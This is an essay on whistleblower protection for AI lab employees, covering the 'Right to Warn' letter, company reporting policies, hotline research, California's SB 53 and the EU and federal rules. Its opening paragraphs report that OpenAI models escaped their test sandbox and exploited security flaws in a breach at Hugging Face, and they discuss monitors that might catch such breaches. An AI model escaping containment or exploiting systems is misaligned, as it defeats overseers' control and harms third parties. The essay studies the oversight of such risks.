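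OpenAI's own technical report suggests that the two were right about the monitoring. According to *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), the report says that in late May OpenAI saw models escaping their sandbox, the sealed-off environment in which it tests them, and let the evaluation continue. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) also reports that the company failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws.

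In late October OpenAI said it had replayed the incident to its new monitors, which flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. This is encouraging, but building a monitor that catches an attack is much easier after studying that attack. OpenAI would also need to say how often the monitors raise false alarms, since staff soon learn to ignore an alarm that goes off every day. The evaluation continued after the escapes in May, so a louder alarm might not have stopped it either.

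The executives may have a better defence than their reported reply suggests. They presumably hear many worries, most of which come to nothing, and the critics' letter, which summarises the reply in one sentence, may have left out a promise to look into the problem later. It isn't publicly known whether the employees put their warning in writing, or took it to the safety committee or the board after the executives turned them down. But the executives, as reported, didn't dispute the facts. An executive who thought the monitoring was adequate would probably have said so, and one who thought it was inadequate could have asked how long it would take to improve, which was perhaps a week.

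OpenAI left these warnings out of its August reply to Congress and didn't hand over the logs that members had requested, according to Representative Casar's office. So the lawmakers learned from a newspaper what OpenAI's executives had known for months, which gives employees a strong reason to take their concerns to the press.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

Two years earlier, on June 4, 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published an open letter asking for ways around an unresponsive company. They wrote that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except "the very companies that may be failing to address these issues". Ordinary whistleblower protection didn't help, they argued, because it deals with illegal acts and nobody yet regulated many of the risks they had in mind. In the text that VentureBeat printed, they asked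 AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested pay.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support open criticism and let staff raise concerns with all of these bodies and the public, provided they protect trade secrets.
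4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

OpenAI had largely conceded the letter's first demand in May, when it released most former employees from their non-disparagement agreements. It had also set up a hotline, the Integrity Line, three months before the letter, but a company's own hotline doesn't send reports to an independent organisation, and staff have to trust that it is anonymous. The four current OpenAI employees who signed the letter did so anonymously, while Neel Nanda, the only current DeepMind employee to sign, did so by name.

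Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, called the letter a serious mistake. He agreed that a field with dangerous products needs some protection for whistleblowers. But he argued that disclosing a frontier company's confidential information could be dangerous, however good the motive, and that the letter would let safety staff disclose whatever they judged right. He would have accepted a narrower request for freedom to discuss risks without disclosing confidential material. He also warned that product teams would stop inviting safety staff to meetings if they expected them to go public later.

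A rule that makes it safer to report hazards could also lead colleagues to keep engineers out of meetings, so that the engineers learn about fewer hazards to report.

In his main objection, Achiam overstates what the signatories asked for. They accepted that people should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily, and that they should first use a good anonymous process once one existed. But he had found a real weakness, because the letter doesn't specify who decides that a process has failed. An employee with that power could lose an argument, claim that the process had failed and publish a training method, while a company would never find that its own process had failed. The second demand was for an independent body that could receive secrets under its own duty of confidentiality, which would avoid most of this problem.

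### What five companies promise

The leading companies differ in what their public documents ask staff to report. Google's and Meta's documents are company-wide codes of conduct that cover everything from bribery to harassment. The other three companies have published documents more specific to AI.

| Company | Public document | What staff can report | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) | Concerns about AI safety, law or company policy | Managers, an anonymous hotline, government agencies |
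| Anthropic | *Responsible Scaling Policy* (October 2024 version) | Breaches of that policy | The officer in charge of the policy, anonymously, or the board if the report is about that officer |
| Google DeepMind | Google's *Code of Conduct* | Breaches of the code or the law | Managers, human resources, a compliance helpline |
| Meta | *Code of Conduct* | Breaches of the code or the law | Managers, human resources, a hotline |
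| xAI | *Risk Management Framework* (2025) | Imminent threats to public safety | Government agencies |

The engineer with the medical chatbot would find OpenAI's policy the easiest to use, because it covers a safety concern even if nobody has broken a rule. Under Anthropic's document, the engineer would have to say which commitment the company had broken. xAI's framework usefully names an outside recipient, but its "imminent" standard would be hard to meet for a fault that might kill one patient in the next year.

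These differences matter less than they did, because California law now requires every large frontier developer to run an anonymous reporting channel for staff who manage serious risks. Companies may also have better internal rules than the ones they publish. Publishing the rules still helps, because an employee can hold a company to a promise that reporters and judges can read.

A written policy is also a proxy, and an easy one to improve. The *AI Safety Index*, from the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, grades AI companies partly on their whistleblowing policies. A company can raise its grade by publishing a good policy without answering reports any faster. OpenAI gave an early example of the gap between rules and practice. Its code for suppliers required them to protect whistleblowers and give them reporting channels, and in a 2024 letter, Senator Schatz's office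 asked whether OpenAI did the same.

None of the five companies appears to publish how many safety reports it receives or how many of those reports delayed a launch. The best evidence on how to interpret such numbers comes from other industries.

### What a busy hotline means

Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch, two accounting researchers, obtained data from NAVEX Global, a large supplier of corporate hotlines. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), they analysed more than a million reports made between 2004 and 2017 by employees of over 900 listed American companies. They compared each firm's number of reports with the lawsuits and government fines that followed, allowing for the firm's size and other characteristics.

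In a 2018 summary for Harvard Business Review, Welch and Stubben said that a one-standard-deviation increase in the use of internal reporting hotlines was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% less paid in settlements over three years. One standard deviation is roughly the difference between an average firm and one that uses its hotline more than five in six firms do.

Firms with more hotline reports may face fewer lawsuits because managers who hear about a problem early can fix it before it ends in court. This fits Edmondson's finding that better-led hospital units reported more drug errors. But Stubben and Welch couldn't assign hotlines to firms at random, and a well-run company may have both more trusting employees and fewer lawsuits without one causing the other. All the firms had bought a hotline from the same supplier, which has a commercial interest in the result. Most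 calls to corporate hotlines concern personnel matters, so the study provides little evidence about whether reports prevent dangerous products.

Lawsuits are also an imperfect measure of harm. A firm that learns of a fault through its hotline could reduce what it pays either by repairing the fault or by preparing a defence early and settling quietly with the first victim.

Even so, the study is a strong reason not to reward managers for a low count. If anything, an executive who sees few reports should be more concerned. The study doesn't support a target for high counts either, because as far as anyone knows, the firms in it weren't paying managers to generate reports, and doing so would change what the count indicates.

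Suppose a company's investigators can look into 20 reports a month. The hotline receives 20, two of which describe serious hazards, so the investigators reach both. The chief executive then sets a target of 100 reports a month, and managers meet it by having everyone report broken chairs and slow laptops. If the investigators picked 20 of the 100 at random, they would have a 64% chance of missing both serious reports. Real investigators would do better because they can recognize obvious dangers, but a serious hazard can look trivial at first.

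A board could learn more by testing the hotline than by counting the reports it receives. An auditor could have an employee report a realistic but invented fault, and see how long the report takes to reach someone who could delay a launch and whether its wording changes on the way. Managers can't easily manipulate the result if they don't know which report is the test. The board would have to run these tests sparingly, since each one takes up investigators' time, and it should tell staff afterwards. It could also ask for the date and outcome of the last serious warning that changed a decision, because if nobody can remember one, either the company has been very lucky or the channel doesn't work.

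### What the law protects

Whistleblower laws mostly deal with retaliation, but some also require companies to provide an internal channel for employees to report concerns. California's SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, does both and took effect on January 1, 2026.

SB 53 protects employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents at a company that trains frontier models. It covers reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate, but not reports to the press or an independent evaluator. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous channel, send the person who made a report monthly updates on what has happened, and report to directors every quarter. The monthly update is a clever requirement because it creates a written record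 even if nothing has happened.

The employee must have reasonable cause to believe one of two things. The first is that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a "catastrophic risk". This is a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must be of a listed kind, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) argue that this threshold is too high in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*.

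SB 53 is broader than its critics suggest because it also covers reports that a company has violated the law itself, a ground they don't discuss. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so an employee can report that the company is ignoring its framework without having to predict 50 deaths. However, employees have less to report if their company promises less in its framework.

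The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive covers more people, including contractors, job applicants and former staff. It protects them when they report breaches of listed European laws, which have included the AI Act since August 2, 2026. They can go straight to the authorities. They can also go public if nobody takes appropriate action within a set period, usually three months, or if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger. This is close to the fourth demand of the "Right to Warn" letter, but adds a deadline for deciding when a process has failed. If an employer punishes someone who has reported, the employer has to prove that the report wasn't the reason.

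The directive's weakness is that it requires a breach of the law. Constantin noted that Europe's rules may not cover the model that OpenAI blamed for the Hugging Face attack. The AI Act mainly covers systems that companies put on the European market, whereas the most worrying incidents of 2026 involved models in testing. It is also unclear how much the directive would help an engineer employed in California.

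The United States has no equivalent federal law for AI employees. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. In June 2026, Grassley and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. A separate bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, also includes whistleblower provisions. Congress does not appear to have enacted any of these by early December 2026, and bills still pending when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse.

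| | SB 53 (California) | EU directive and AI Act | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Employees who deal with critical safety risks at frontier developers | Workers, contractors, applicants and former staff | Employees; the defence-bill version adds contractors |
| What | Danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | Breaches of the AI Act and other listed laws | Breaches of law, or a substantial and specific danger to health, safety or national security |
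| Reports to | Managers, certain colleagues, state and federal authorities | The company, authorities and sometimes the public | The company and public authorities |
| Status, December 2026 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Covers the AI Act since August 2, 2026 | Not enacted |

SB 53 may not last in its present form. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a House draft from June 2026 would override state AI laws for three years. If Congress passed something similar without replacing the state's protection for employees, employees could be less protected than they are now.

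### Dangers that break no law

Many of the risks that worry AI researchers aren't illegal. No statute sets how closely a company must watch a model during a test, or how many lethal answers a chatbot may give before its maker must delay the launch. Most American whistleblower laws for private-sector employees protect people who report a violation, so an engineer who reports a frightening but lawful test result can be left without their protection. The securities rule against contracts that impede reports to the SEC has the same limit.

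The medical chatbot example shows how uneven the coverage is. SB 53 probably doesn't protect the chatbot's engineer, because the chatbot would harm patients one at a time and bad medical advice isn't on the law's list of catastrophic incidents. The EU directive might protect the engineer better, since it also covers product safety and public health. Under the proposed federal act, a real chance that the chatbot would recommend lethal doses might well count as a "substantial and specific danger".

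The two OpenAI employees are a harder case. They made their reports to executives, who are valid recipients under SB 53. But a break-in at another company's servers can happen without injuring anyone or costing a billion dollars, so they might have had to show that OpenAI was breaking a promise in its safety framework. Sayidali and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether current law would protect someone who saw the risk of the Hugging Face attack beforehand and told a government body.

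Their preferred standard, "substantial and specific danger", has protected federal employees for decades, and New York has extended it to private employees. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), a federal appeals court said that judges should consider how likely the harm is, how soon it might come and how serious it would be. Sayidali and colleagues are right that this doesn't require a catastrophe, but it does favour near and definite dangers. An engineer who says that a chatbot gives lethal advice in 3% of tests could probably meet the standard. A researcher who thinks that the model after next might deceive its developers, with a probability nobody can agree on, might well not meet it, even though the "Right to Warn" signatories had that kind of risk most in mind.

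### Objections to wider protection

Employers have reasons to resist a standard based on danger. Courts can usually decide whether a company broke a law, but experts at the same company disagree about whether a model is too dangerous to release. A broad standard could turn an ordinary disagreement about a launch into a protected disclosure. An employee who expects to be fired for poor work could also file a safety concern first to make the dismissal look like retaliation.

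These drawbacks are real. Nearly every dismissal of a safety researcher would follow a protected report, so the company would need good records to defend itself. OpenAI says it dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026 for mishandling information. If they had brought a whistleblower claim, OpenAI would have had to show its evidence to a judge or an agency. Some executives will see that as a burden, but it would also have been the quickest way for OpenAI to clear its name. Employers also fear a flood of weak claims. New York has offered private employees this protection since 2022, so lawmakers can check whether that has happened there.

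Achiam's worry about dangerous disclosures applies much less to SB 53 and the federal proposal than to the open letter, because they protect reports to managers and officials, who can receive a description of a security flaw without publishing it. But officials sometimes leak, and foreign spies do break into government systems, so an agency that invites such reports needs money for secure storage and for staff who can understand the reports. Without such staff, it might leave a good warning unread for months.

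Some companies would prefer employees to report internally first, which makes sense because the people who built a model can usually fix it fastest. But requiring this also gives the company time to find out who is complaining and prepare its response. American securities law has the opposite problem. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the retaliation rules in the Dodd-Frank Act protect only people who have reported to the SEC. The rules therefore did not protect Paul Somers, who had complained to senior managers before the company dismissed him. A well-advised employee now has a reason to go to the government before telling the boss. SB 53 and the federal proposal avoid this by protecting both internal reports and reports to the government.

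Others think voluntary commitments are enough without new law. President Trump called the September 2026 White House accord on outside evaluators "morally binding". Koch objects that under such a system a company shares what it wants and hides the rest, and cites at least one incident that OpenAI kept quiet for weeks until outside investigators found it. Altman has said the company was not as fast as it would have liked. Evaluators can examine only the incidents they know about, and often only an employee will be able to tell them about others.

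None of these laws would have required OpenAI's executives to take the two employees' advice. SB 53 comes closest by requiring quarterly reports to directors on concerns raised through the anonymous channel, but executives don't have to pass on warnings they receive in meetings.
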